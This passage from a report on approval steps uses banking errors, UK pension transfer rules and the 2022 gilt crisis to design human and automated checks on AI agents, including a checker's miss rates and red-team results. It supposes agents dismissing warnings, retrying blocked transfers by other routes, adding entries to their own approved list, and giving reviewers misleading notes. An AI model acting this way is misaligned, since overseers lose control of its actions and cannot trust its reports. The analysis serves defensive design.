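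In February 2021, the trial judge let those lenders keep the money under a New York rule that can protect creditors who are repaid by mistake. The Second Circuit overturned that judgment in September 2022 because the lenders had notice of the mistake and were not yet entitled to repayment. That December, Citibank settled with all ten lenders still in the dispute, according to Law360's *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers*.

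### Unread warnings and a shared mistake

The trader in London could have stopped the trade by reading the final confirmation and comparing its total with the intended $58m, which required no specialist knowledge. A second person who knew that amount would probably have caught the mistake too, if they had read the screen.

More careful reading would have helped much less with the Revlon payment. Each reviewer could see that the principal field pointed to the wash account, and each wrongly concluded that the principal would stay in the bank. A fourth reviewer with the same belief would have added very little protection. The reviewers needed different information, such as the software's instructions or a list of the payments about to leave the bank, with amounts.

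Repeated review is much less effective when the reviewers share a false belief. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that each of three reviewers misses 100 of every 1,000 errors. If their mistakes are independent, only one error gets past all three. But if half of each reviewer's misses come from a false belief that all three share, about 50 get through. Two reviewers would let through about 53, so the third stops only two or three more.

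Automatic checks can also share a weakness. In London, the value field and the basket warning both depended on the same price feed, although they looked like separate safeguards. The hard limits on individual orders and the final confirmation still worked without the index price, and the confirmation correctly added up the remaining orders.

### Approving an agent's order

The comparison with AI agents is limited because neither system had proposed the transaction or tried to persuade anyone to approve it, as an AI agent might. The London algorithm followed the trader's order, and Citibank's software followed its settings. The two cases also became public because they went so badly wrong. They show how an approval step can fail, but they are weaker evidence of how often it does, because we can't tell from them how many mistakes the same procedures had caught before.

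If the trustees' agent places the orders for the £200 million switch through a system built for people, the soft-block warnings may go to the agent, which could dismiss them all without a person seeing any. The trustees could then lose a safeguard they think they still have. For each soft block, the scheme should decide in advance whether it becomes a hard block for the agent or goes to a named person.

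Hard blocks also need limits that suit the decision. Citigroup's $4bn limit would have stopped a $444bn basket, but not a $2.9bn basket that was 50 times too large. A similar limit would be useless for a pension scheme with £2bn of assets. If the trustees approve the sale of £200m of shares, a hard block at £210m would catch an agent that confused pounds with units. It would miss a sale of the right amount of the wrong fund, so someone would have to check the orders directly to find that error.

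When a hard block stops part of an agent's plan, the rest should wait too. The blocks in London cancelled 58 orders and let the other 291 continue, although that many blocks were a strong sign that something was wrong with the whole basket. The remaining orders also no longer matched any trade the bank had intended. In the trustees' switch, a block on the bond purchases alone could leave the agent selling shares and holding the proceeds in cash.

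Missing data should also stop the order. The London system replaced an unknown price with −1 and produced a number that looked right. An agent could make a similar mistake if it found no record of the saver's guaranteed annuity and concluded that she had none.

An agent can also pass a mistake on to its reviewers. Suppose it ticks a box on the transfer form, wrongly believing this will preserve the guarantee, then writes "guarantee preserved" on the approval screen. Reviewers who rely on that note would repeat the Revlon error. An administrator could catch the mistake by asking the old scheme what income the saver would be entitled to after the transfer, which checks the result rather than the setting.

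The person monitoring the trades in the trustees' switch should have the board's signed decision and a way to halt the agent. The covering desk at Citigroup had hundreds of alerts but apparently didn't know what the trader had meant to sell. Someone who knows the board approved £200 million can recognise a mistake as soon as sales exceed that amount, without having to work out why the market is falling.

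## What pension approvals have shown in practice

Some pension advisers have earned their fee only when a transfer went ahead, whereas nobody at Citigroup stood to gain from approving the wrong transaction. UK authorities have documented the results of this arrangement. They have also studied warnings that mostly delayed ordinary transfers, and pension schemes that could not release money as fast as markets moved. None of these events involved an AI agent, so any lessons for agents are inferences.

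### Compulsory advice and the British Steel transfers

Since April 2015, UK law has required most people to take advice from an authorised financial adviser before giving up a defined benefit pension worth more than £30,000. The requirement began when people gained the freedom to spend defined contribution savings as they liked, which gave members of defined benefit schemes a reason to leave. The advice rule can also cover a pot with a guaranteed annuity, so it may apply to the 58-year-old saver.

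The adviser cannot veto a transfer. The old scheme must check that the member has taken advice, but it does not have to know what the adviser recommended. A member can therefore transfer against the advice if she finds a provider that will accept her. The main protection is that the FCA tells advisers to start by assuming that a transfer will be unsuitable in most cases.

The British Steel Pension Scheme tested this arrangement in 2017. According to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the British Steel Pension Scheme* (2022), the scheme had about 130,000 members and £13.3bn of assets before its employer, Tata Steel UK, got into financial difficulty and separated from it. Members could join a successor scheme, which offered smaller future increases, or stay and enter the Pension Protection Fund, a safety net that typically pays somewhat less than the original pension. About 44,000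 people who were no longer active members but had not yet started their pensions could also transfer their money out. Members had until December 2017 to choose between the schemes, and those transferring out had until February 2018 to submit their documents.

| British Steel transfers | Figure |
|---|---|
| Members who transferred out | 7,834, or about 18% of those eligible |
| Money they took with them | £2.8bn |
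| Average transfer value | £365,000 |
| Leavers who had taken regulated advice | About 95% |
| Advised members who went on to transfer | 79% |
| Cases in which the FCA judged the advice unsuitable | 47% |
| Cases in which suitability was unclear | 32% |

Nearly everyone who left had taken the required advice, but the FCA could not confirm that the advice was suitable in about four out of five cases. If the 47% rate of unsuitable advice held for all of the roughly 7,400 advised leavers, about 3,500 people would have received unsuitable advice. In 17% of transfers, the adviser also put the member into investments that did not fit their needs.

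Most of the advisers earned nothing unless the member transferred, so they had a financial interest in the transfers they were reviewing. Suppose an adviser charged 2% of the average transfer value. She would earn £7,300 for recommending a transfer and nothing for recommending that the member stay, for the same amount of work.

Pay probably explains only part of the result. Advisers elsewhere were often paid the same way, and the FCA found unsuitable advice in 17% of defined benefit transfers across the wider market. The steelworkers had little time, many distrusted their employer, and most had little experience of advisers or pension decisions. Many local firms had never handled large numbers of transfers, and some responded badly to the sudden demand.

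The FCA also did not know how many members had requested a transfer. Trustees and administrators had that number, but the FCA does not authorise them. About 369 advice firms were involved, and only five were large enough to have regular contact with the FCA.

In December 2017, late in the process, the trustees wrote to about 12,000 members who had asked for a transfer quotation, urging caution in a letter agreed with regulators. By January 2018, 2,054 transfers had gone through, and almost three-quarters of the eventual total came after that. The letter may still have helped, since thousands who asked for a quotation never transferred, but nobody knows how many would have stayed without it.

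### What the transfers cost, and the ban on success fees

The losses are only partly known. The Financial Services Compensation Scheme, which pays claims against firms that have collapsed, had found an average loss of £82,600 in the British Steel claims it had resolved by March 2022, with the largest at £489,000. It could pay at most £50,000 or £85,000 per claim, depending on when the firm failed, so members with successful claims were £18m short in total. These figures leave out clients of firms that were still trading and members who had not complained. By March 2022, only a quarter of those who transferred on advice had made a complaint seeking redress. The FCA later set up a compulsory redress scheme, which began in February 2023.

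Since October 2020, the FCA has banned advisers from charging only when a pension transfer goes ahead, with narrow exceptions, mainly for people in serious ill health or financial difficulty. The ban removes the strongest conflict of interest but leaves a weaker one, because an adviser who will manage the transferred pension for an annual fee still earns more if the transfer goes ahead.

It also makes honest advice harder for some people to buy. A member who would once have paid from her pot must now find the money elsewhere, for advice that may well be to stay where she is. Fewer firms now offer the advice. The National Audit Office counted at least 44 that gave up this work after the FCA intervened, and found that insurance for it had become much more expensive. These are real drawbacks, but free access to a reviewer who earns nothing by refusing is worth little when refusal is usually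 the right answer.

An AI agent's approval step could recreate the steelworkers' problem even if the saver is charged nothing. Suppose a provider pays the agent's developer for each completed transfer and employs an authorised adviser to approve the agent's proposals. If the adviser's bonus depends on completed transfers, her approval carries a professional's name without being an independent judgement. Her pay should be the same whether she approves or refuses.

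The old scheme should also receive the recommendation itself, not only proof that somebody gave advice. An agent could attach it to the transfer request automatically. If the adviser had advised against the transfer, the scheme could ask the saver whether she understood that before releasing the money, and she would still have the right to decide.

Agents may make sudden surges in transfer requests worse. The steelworkers had to find advisers, attend meetings and fill in forms, which spread their requests over months. Thousands of agents that read the same bad news about an employer could prepare transfers within a morning. To keep the queue from growing until approvers stop reading the cases, a firm would need to limit how many cases each approver takes, and someone would have to monitor the total across customers.

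### Red and amber flags

Since November 2021, trustees and pension providers have had to check most pension transfers for signs of a scam. They can refuse a transfer if they find a red flag, such as a cold call that led to the request. If they find an amber flag, such as unclear charges, they send the saver to an appointment with the Money and Pensions Service, a public body, to learn about the risks of scams. The transfer can then go ahead if the saver still wants it.

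Transfers to a few types of destination, including public service schemes and authorised master trusts, which serve many employers, can skip the search for flags. This shortcut initially spared few transfers from the full check. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Review of the Occupational and Personal Pension Schemes (Conditions for Transfers) Regulations* (2023) had enough detail to identify the route taken by 130,000 transfers. Only 3% used the shortcut, while 83% went through the full check and produced no flag.

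The department's wider data covered about 290,000 transfer requests that 11 providers and administrators closed during 2022.

| | Amber flag | Red flag |
|---|---|---|
| Transfers with at least one | 2,400 | 300 |
| What happens next | The saver attends an appointment, then decides | The scheme can refuse |
| Most common reason | Overseas investments (57%) | The member did not supply required information (47%) |
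| Second | High-risk or unregulated investments (15%) | No proof of having taken the guidance (26%) |
| Third | Unclear or high charges (10%) | Someone carried out regulated work without authorisation (17%) |

Flags therefore appeared on about 1% of transfers, but the true share may be higher because some schemes let flagged transfers through under their own rules instead of the statutory ones, and the department did not count those as flagged. About 5% of all transfers, or 14,500, went through under schemes' own rules, although many of them may never have had a flag. Some firms put nearly 99% of transfers through the statutory process without a flag, while others did so for fewer than 20%.

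After an amber flag, 96% of transfers went ahead. This is not a failure rate, because the appointment was not meant to stop every flagged transfer. But even if every transfer that stopped was a scam, 24 other savers had to attend an appointment for each scam stopped. Those 24 could include savers whom the appointment failed to protect from a scam. The department could not calculate a false-alarm rate because it did not know which transfers were sound.

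### How many scams the flags stopped

The government estimates that the rules have stopped about 2,000 suspicious transfers. The department started with about 12,600 appointments between December 2021 and February 2023, and assumed that 4% of them ended with the transfer abandoned, as in its data from providers. That gave roughly 500 stopped transfers. In the same data, red flags stopped three transfers for every one stopped after an amber flag, so the department assumed the same ratio applied and added 1,500 for red flags.

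Stopping 2,000 scams would have saved about £40m, based on the average reported loss of £21,000 in 2022. The 2023 review warned that it could not say what proportion of the transfers were fraudulent, so the £40m was likely too high. Three years later, the Department for Work and Pensions' *Protecting Pension Savers* (2026), a consultation on changing the rules, still describes the 2,000 transfers as "potentially involving fraud" but treats them as proof that the rules are effective.

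Nearly three-quarters of red flags came from missing information or missing proof of guidance, which is another reason to interpret the figures cautiously. A fraudster might well abandon a victim's transfer when the scheme asks for documents, but so might a busy saver who cannot find a payslip, and both would look the same in the figures. On the other hand, the count cannot include scams that fraudsters never attempted because they expected the checks, so it may miss part of the benefit.

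Fraud reports could not settle the question at the time, because victims often take years to realise what has happened, and most cases reported in 2021 and 2022 began before the rules took effect. An AI agent's supplier could make the same mistake as the 2026 consultation by counting every blocked transfer as a prevented loss. The supplier would need to follow up a sample of blocked cases to find out how many were dangerous.

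### A warning about ordinary investments

Overseas investments trigger more amber flags than anything else. The rule was meant to catch exotic schemes abroad, such as unbuilt hotels, but an ordinary world share fund also invests overseas. A sign that appears in most sound transfers as well as most fraudulent ones does little to distinguish them.

Providers gave overseas investments as the reason for 57% of amber flags, while 37% of people who attended appointments named that reason. Many of the other attendees did not know why they were there. Among those who did know, the share was 64%, according to the Department for Work and Pensions' *Options assessment* (2026). More recently, the overseas investments flag was the only cause of over a third of appointments.

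Investment International's *Lessons from the 'amber flag' fiasco* cites a freedom of information request showing that, of 8,395 amber flags in the first 11 months, 3,019 concerned overseas investments and only 211 concerned complex investment structures. The article is an opinion piece promoting a pension platform for people who move between countries, so its author has an interest in easier transfers. It also repeats a suspicion that some providers welcomed the delays because frustrated savers might give up on transferring their money.

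The article gives no evidence for that suspicion, but a provider does earn charges on a pot until the saver moves it. The old provider can therefore profit from refusing a transfer, just as the steelworkers' advisers profited from transfers. If an agent relies on the old provider to check for a guarantee, the agent should ask for the document that proves the guarantee as well as the provider's opinion.

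The false alarms delayed other people. Average waits for an appointment rose from two weeks to six, mainly because of the overseas flag. For the saver in the invented case, six weeks of higher charges would cost about £69, a small amount to pay to avoid a scam. It was more worrying that people whose transfers showed signs of fraud had to wait behind people who owned ordinary share funds, and that cases nobody considered suspicious took up adviser and guidance time.

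Some savers who were combining several old pots had to attend several appointments because each scheme raised its own flag. Another complaint was about the red flag for incentives, which was meant to catch fraudsters who offer cash or gifts for a transfer. Schemes interpreted it differently, and some blocked transfers over ordinary promotional offers. By the time of the 2023 review, the Pensions Ombudsman had received only a few complaints, mostly about transfers blocked by red flags.

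Of the people at the appointments, 43% did not know which type of flag had led to their appointment. This is perhaps the most useful figure for designers, because the guidance could cover scams in general, but these savers had no particular danger to look for. A specific reason, such as "your new fund invests in an unregulated property company", would have given them something to investigate.

The flags also cover only signs of fraud. A transfer to an honest provider with low charges could pass without a flag and still cost the saver her £4,000 a year. If an agent displayed "scam checks passed" beside its proposal, she might take this as approval of the transfer itself.

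An AI assistant could create a new kind of red flag. Schemes may refuse a transfer if someone without authorisation has done regulated work in connection with it, and an assistant that recommends a named provider might be doing that. Schemes that took a strict view might block transfers by savers who had followed good advice from an assistant. Some savers would probably learn not to mention the assistant when the scheme asked.

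### The changes due in April 2027

The government first tried to clarify the rules. In July 2022, the department and the Pensions Regulator issued a joint statement on what the disputed wording meant, but later data showed that schemes still interpreted it in different ways. The department concluded that it had to change the rules. Likewise, a trustee board whose agent keeps raising useless alarms may do better to change what triggers them than to tell reviewers which ones to ignore.

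The department consulted in June and July 2026. It responded on 4 November and intends the changes to take effect in April 2027, according to Professional Pensions' *DWP publishes response to pension transfer regulations consultation* (2026). A&O Shearman reports that the government will proceed broadly as proposed.

| Rule | Before the change | From April 2027, if Parliament's timetable holds |
|---|---|---|
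| Overseas investments | Amber flag | No flag |
| Transfer to a provider outside the listed types | Full check for flags | No search for flags if trustees think the scheme is probably reputable |
| Guidance taken in the past 12 months | Another appointment for each flagged transfer | No repeat, except for small self-administered schemes |
| Small self-administered scheme, with no proven link through employment | Often amber | Red flag |
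| The same type of scheme, with a proven link | Flag only if something else is wrong | Amber flag |

Small self-administered schemes are pensions that company directors typically set up for themselves and a few senior staff. Members can choose unusual investments, including loans to the employer, and fraudsters have misused some of these schemes. The government is keeping the red flag for incentives despite complaints, because it considers incentives a good sign of a scam. Trustees who judge a receiving scheme reputable will be able to approve the transfer without considering that flag.

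The new check on small schemes shows how a warning can justify its cost. The department assumes about 100 transfers a year into these schemes, and its evidence suggests that up to one in ten could be fraudulent. Checking each transfer for an employment link would take an hour of staff time and cost about £3,900 a year in total. The average reported loss from investment-based pension fraud is £38,400, so stopping one such fraud would pay for nearly ten years of checks. These figures are rough, and the fraud estimate comes from an internal statement by the police reporting service, but the check would be worthwhile even if the true fraud rate were much lower.

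The Department for Work and Pensions expects the largest saving to come from a new shortcut that will let trustees look less closely at transfers to reputable providers. It expects the shortcut to save schemes £14.7m over ten years, compared with £1.5m from dropping the overseas flag. Trustees will be able to consider their existing relationship with the provider, its investments, its charges and any past warnings.

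However, the standard of proof trustees must apply when deciding whether a destination qualifies for the shortcut will fall from beyond reasonable doubt to more likely than not. The lower standard may be acceptable because they will be judging whether the provider is reputable. It would be a poor standard for an agent deciding whether the saver's transfer is sound. In the earlier example, the agent had to be 99.3% sure before acting without asking.

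An agent could use a similar list of approved providers to avoid needless questions, if a person controls the list. If the agent could add providers itself, it could remove its own approval step. Entries should also expire, because a provider that was reputable in 2027 may have new owners by 2030.

### The gilt crisis of September 2022

More time would have helped many steelworkers. In September 2022, hundreds of pension schemes had to decide faster than their procedures allowed.

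Many defined benefit schemes hold gilts, which are UK government bonds, so that their assets rise and fall in line with the cost of the pensions they have promised. This approach is called liability-driven investment. Some schemes borrow to buy gilts, which leaves more of their own money for shares and other investments. The lender requires collateral, meaning assets it can keep if the borrower does not repay. When interest rates on gilts rise, gilt prices fall and the lender asks for more collateral.

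Suppose the £2bn scheme has put £100m into a fund that borrows another £200m and holds £300m of long-dated gilts. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the fund loses £60m for each percentage point that gilt yields rise.

| Rise in yields | Value of gilts | Loan | The scheme's stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | £300m | £200m | £100m |
| 1 point | £240m | £200m | £40m |
| 2 points | £180m | £200m | −£20m |

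The fund starts with £3 of gilts for every £1 of the scheme's money. After yields rise by one percentage point, it has £6 of gilts for every £1 of the scheme's money that remains. To restore the original ratio, either the scheme must add £40m in cash or the fund must sell £120m of gilts and repay part of the loan. If neither happens and yields rise by another point, the scheme loses the rest of its money in the fund.

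Higher yields also reduce the estimated cost of the scheme's future pensions, often by more than its assets have lost, so its funding position can improve on the day it runs out of collateral. The trustees' problem is getting cash to the right account in time.

On Friday 23 September 2022, the UK government announced large tax cuts without explaining how it would pay for them. Yields on 30-year gilts rose by more than a percentage point in a few days. Funds that needed to reduce their borrowing sold gilts, which pushed prices down and yields up again, so other funds needed collateral too. The Bank of England began buying gilts on 28 September to break this cycle, and had bought £19.3bn of them by the time it stopped on 14 October.

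Sarah Breeden, then the Bank's executive director for financial stability, described the delay in a speech that November. Larger schemes generally had their own arrangements with a manager. Many smaller schemes invested in pooled funds, which made up only about 10% to 15% of the market but had many investors. Yields moved faster than those investors could supply new money. A pooled fund also could not draw on a scheme's other assets, because its claim was limited to what the scheme had invested.

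Slow trustee approval was one of several causes. A board that met quarterly might have had to find its members, obtain advice, agree what to sell and collect signatures. Even if the trustees had signed within an hour, they might have waited days for another fund's next dealing date and then for the sale to settle. It is therefore unclear how much of the damage faster approval would have prevented. Some managers reduced schemes' gilt holdings when collateral did not arrive. Those schemes then had less protection when yields fell back after the Bank's intervention and the cost of their pensions rose again.

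### Buffers and authority agreed in advance

Regulators asked for more collateral and faster decisions. In March 2023, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the financial system, recommended that these funds be able to survive a rise in yields of at least 2.5 percentage points, plus a margin for day-to-day movements. The Pensions Regulator turned this into guidance for trustees the following month. It expected schemes to be able to restore their collateral buffer within about five days, and schemes that needed longer to hold a larger buffer.

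Under the guidance, trustees should also know in advance which assets they would sell and in what order, who could give the instruction, and whether those people would be available. If a scheme's only two authorised signatories are both on holiday, it can fail to meet a collateral call while holding hundreds of millions of pounds in shares. Trustees could delegate some of this to a manager, who could then move money without waiting for the board.

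In the invented example, the scheme needs a stake of £150m to survive a rise of 2.5 points, because each point costs it £60m. It must add another £50m. If that money comes from shares that would have earned three percentage points a year more, the buffer costs the scheme £1.5m a year. Part of that cost comes from giving people time to decide. A scheme that can respond in a day may need a smaller buffer, although the regulators' minimum limits the saving.

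This suggests that trustees who use an agent should settle the emergency procedure before there is an emergency. The agent can monitor the buffer continuously and ask for approval while the trustees still have time to consider it. In the example, it might alert them when the remaining stake would survive a further rise of only 1.5 points, and attach a proposed sale and prepared orders. If it waited until the lender called, the trustees would have little time to do anything but approve whatever it had drafted.

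The trustees could agree beforehand that any two of four named people may release up to £60m from the scheme's listed share funds. The authority would cover only payments to the scheme's existing collateral account and lapse after five working days unless the board renewed it. The agent would still have to stop if it received new account details, even at the risk of missing the lender's deadline.

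It is harder to say whether the agent should be able to release the money alone. The case for this is fairly strong if nobody answers and the cash is already available, because a standing mandate to move cash into an existing collateral account is narrow and the trustees can normally get the money back when yields fall. But one of the four should decide whether to sell shares to raise the cash, because the trustees may prefer to accept a smaller gilt holding than to sell shares after a bad week.

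Speed can also make matters worse for everyone. If agents at a thousand schemes had responded on 26 September by selling gilts within seconds, they would have deepened the fall that triggered the sales, even if each had followed its mandate correctly. A plan that uses cash first, then sells assets that other schemes are not selling, is less likely to deepen a fall. Trustees have a reason to keep a person involved in decisions to sell gilts, even when an agent could act sooner, because the person can ring the manager, find out who else is selling, and decide to use cash instead.

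## How to keep the check effective and test it

Keeping a person involved in a decision to sell gilts helps only if she has the time and attention to think about it. Most remedies for careless approval try to protect one or the other. They all have drawbacks, usually delay, extra work or refusals of sound proposals.

### Fewer and larger requests

Asking for approval more often can make an agent less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a control that sends a reviewer five of a coding agent's actions a day with one that sends five hundred. In its model, each referral uses up some of the reviewer's attention, so the safest referral rate is well below 100%. This result comes from a model, not a study of real reviewers, but users' reports are consistent with it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and files, and found that problems with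 user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, some of them to avoid hundreds of prompts a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files.

A wider standing mandate also reduces the number of requests, but a long run of approvals is a weak reason to grant one. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or deadlines rather than growing trust. Trustees who have approved a hundred rebalancing trades should check how a sample of those trades turned out before letting the agent trade without asking.

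Another way to ask less often is to seek approval for a whole plan instead of each step. Claude Code's users pushed back on plans far more often than on single commands. But a single request at the end is too late. In an experiment with 48 people, *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that confirming an agent's work at intermediate points cut the time to finish a task by 13.54%, and 81% of participants preferred it. This doesn't show that people caught more errors. For the saver's transfer, sensible points to ask for confirmation would be before the agent contacts a new provider and before the old scheme sells her investments.

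A large request can hide a problem in how its parts fit together. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who lets an agent send an auditor "summary totals only". The agent copies the raw invoices into a file, then asks to send it to the auditor. The request looks harmless because the recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary. The researchers asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, on one of four screens.

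| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Sound requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the result of the action | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

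Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The further gain from arranging that information around the result could be due to chance, and the arrangement made no difference when the harm depended on a chain of steps. People also found the two screens with more information much more demanding.

The extra effort would still be worthwhile for a pension transfer if the results carried over. Under the earlier assumptions about the saver's £200,000 pot, moving from the first screen to the last would prevent another £247 in expected losses but forgo £114 in gains from sound transfers. However, half the requests in the experiment were unsafe, and reviewers who rarely see an error would probably do worse on any of these screens.

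### Hard blocks

A hard block works even when nobody is paying attention. Hospitals have good reason to want one, since doctors dismiss most drug warnings. But *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a research review, warns that an alert close to a hard block delayed necessary treatment in a trial that Brian Strom and colleagues published in 2010. The alert discouraged doctors from combining a blood thinner with a particular antibiotic. Doctors held back the second drug after 57% of the alerts, compared with 14% under the hospitals' standard practice. The researchers stopped the trial early because of the delays, which affected four patients.

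A firm block can still let people proceed once they meet a set condition. According to *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety*, some hospital systems let a doctor continue only after a significant step, such as consulting a pharmacist or specialist. Similarly, a pension provider could keep the transfer form locked until the old scheme has confirmed in writing whether the pot carries a guarantee. The delay might cost the saver a month of higher charges, or £50, but the check works even if she doesn't know that such guarantees exist.

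Some agents already combine several levels of control. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites, asks before taking actions with real-world consequences, requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people who supervised an agent were less likely to fall for manipulative web pages in 14 of 16 tasks, but their attention narrowed, their mental workload rose and they felt less in control. Constant supervision is also practical only for short tasks, not for a pension transfer that takes six weeks.

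Refusing should also take no more effort than approving. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions and were less likely to correct wrong ones when doing so took extra work. If a provider wants a written reason for each refusal, it should ask for one of similar length for each approval, or collect the reason for the refusal afterwards.

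### Automated checking first

An automated checker can examine every action, so that people review only the few that need their attention. In one study, the checker in Claude Code caught 89% of the dangerous commands, while testers caught 13.6%. Anthropic has described how the checker works.

Ordinary software first allows low-risk actions, such as reading a file, and any others that the user's narrow rules permit. It suspends rules broad enough to allow almost any command. The agent can also edit project files, because the user can restore an earlier version. An AI model checks every other action before it happens. It first makes a quick yes-or-no judgement that leans towards blocking, then reconsiders only the flagged actions in more detail.

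The checker has more than twenty default rules for blocking actions that destroy data, weaken security, use login details the agent happened to find, or skip a review on a shared system. The user can permit some of these with a clear instruction. But Anthropic designed the checker never to approve sending private code or passwords to an outside destination. A user who wants to do that must leave the automatic mode or run the command herself. Organisations can add their own absolute prohibitions.

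When Claude Code's checker blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. If it is running without an interface for asking a person, it stops.

Letting an agent try again after it is blocked makes sense when it is working on software, but much less when it is moving someone's pension. An agent that is blocked from transferring a saver's whole pension might try to transfer half of it or fill in a different form. One blocked transfer should therefore halt the plan, and the reviewer should see everything the agent attempted.

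The checker also needs different settings for pensions. Its quick first judgement wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff. Reconsidering the flagged actions reduced these false alarms to 0.4%, but raised the share of real dangerous actions it missed from 6.6% to 17%. That trade-off is reasonable for a programmer who runs hundreds of commands a day. If the same rates applied to the saver's transfer, and each false alarm cost £60, the second stage would save about £5 per proposal in false alarms but add £83 in expected losses. The provider should keep the stricter first judgement and send whatever it flags for further checks.

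In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker recognised the danger but accepted a vague instruction, or approval of a similar action, as permission. In one example, it treated an instruction to "clean up" a set of code changes as permission to overwrite their history. A checker could likewise treat "sort out my pension" as permission to transfer the pension, so it should accept only an approval that names the transfer.

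Automated checking has since spread beyond programming. On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that automated checking would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps the following week on Pro, Max and Team plans. Enterprise administrators were to receive an email before the change reached their accounts. Someone who connects one of these apps to their financial accounts may therefore see fewer approval requests. The published test results come only from Claude Code, and they do not establish how well the checker recognises bad financial decisions.

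Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and some of its customers do. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article for Anthropic, describes an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who checks each action by hand when the agent is working on live infrastructure. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, reviews the agent's comments on colleagues' code before they go out, and a manager at Garner Health doesn't let the checker approve messages to other people. Anthropic chose these customers to promote its product, but each keeps a personal check where a mistake would be hard to reverse or would affect someone else, as with a pension transfer.

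The response to a problem matters as much as the checker's ability to find it. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these, such as reading bank transactions or buying travel insurance, went beyond what the user had requested.

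| | Person approves every action | AI model checks first | Person sets rules in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Unrequested actions approved when the person was asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average total time | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The AI model referred all seven unrequested actions to the participants, who approved nearly half. People who set rules in advance mostly postponed the decision, choosing "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Their 16 "never" rules blocked every action they covered.

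Some of the approvals were probably reasonable, since a traveller may be happy for an agent to ring the airport without being told to. Yan also recruited extra people for the group that set rules, so the groups were not fully random. But the results show that a good checker can achieve little if it only passes its warnings to a person who approves the action anyway. For the worst outcomes, such as a payment to an unverified account, the checker should block the action until someone supplies new evidence.

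### When two AI systems make the same mistake

The main objection to automated checking is that the checker may share the agent's errors. Claude Code's checker is an AI model from the same developer as the agent, and models trained on similar material may make the same mistakes. In tests by Kaddour and colleagues, three models from different developers often made identical wrong predictions, so using a checker from a different developer may not solve the problem.

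As with the Revlon reviewers, a shared blind spot matters more than the average catch rate. If 60 of an agent's 200 errors come from a fact missing from the data that both the agent and its checker use, the checker will miss those 60. Even if it catches 90% of the other 140, it still lets 74 errors through in total.

Anthropic reduces one form of this risk by giving the checker only the user's messages and the actions the agent attempts. The checker doesn't receive the agent's explanations, so a plausible argument from the agent can't influence its decision. It also doesn't receive the documents the agent has read, so hidden instructions in them do not reach it. Without this information, however, the checker can't determine whether the agent found an account number in a genuine record or made it up.

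Security tests have only partly answered the objection. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, wrote two sets of attacks, one for Anthropic to use in improving the checker and one that it held back. The checker's miss rate across both sets fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic also commissioned an evaluation from Trajectory Labs, in which none of 720 attempts to hijack the agent through hidden instructions succeeded with the checker on. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with the checker off, so the result is weak evidence of how much the checker helped.

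A checker is more independent if it uses facts the agent did not supply, such as the old scheme's record of guarantees. Hossain and colleagues tested a monitor that recorded where each file came from without relying on the agent's account. It detected 89.2% of 120 violations, and when it could block actions, one agent's rate of completed unsafe actions fell from 43.3% to 5.0%. A person can then concentrate on what neither system can look up, such as whether the saver wants an income for life.

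### Making the approver think first

Some designs, which psychologists call cognitive forcing functions, require people to think before they can accept a recommendation. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of them on 199 people, who looked at photographs of meals and tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants had to answer before they saw its suggestion, some had to wait 30 seconds for it, and some saw it only if they clicked a button. Others received the suggestion immediately, with an explanation.

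When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people followed its suggestion 64% of the time if they saw it immediately, compared with 48% with a forcing design. The forcing designs raised correct answers on these questions from 8% to 27%. But people without any AI help got 49% right, so the designs recovered less than half of the accuracy lost by showing the AI's wrong suggestions immediately. Across all questions, including ones the AI got right, the forcing designs made almost no difference to accuracy. No forcing design was significantly better than the others. People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most. People who enjoy demanding thought benefited more from the forcing designs.

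Later results are weaker. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) asked 214 people to review an AI's plans and drafts for writing tasks, some with deliberate errors. Before deciding, one group answered questions about the plan's assumptions, another considered what would happen if a step changed, a third did both, and a fourth answered no questions. The group that examined assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, but the difference from the group with no questions was not statistically significant. In an analysis that adjusted for differences between participants, the group that examined assumptions was less accurate than the group with no questions. Participants thought answering both sets of questions was most helpful, although it didn't improve their judgement.

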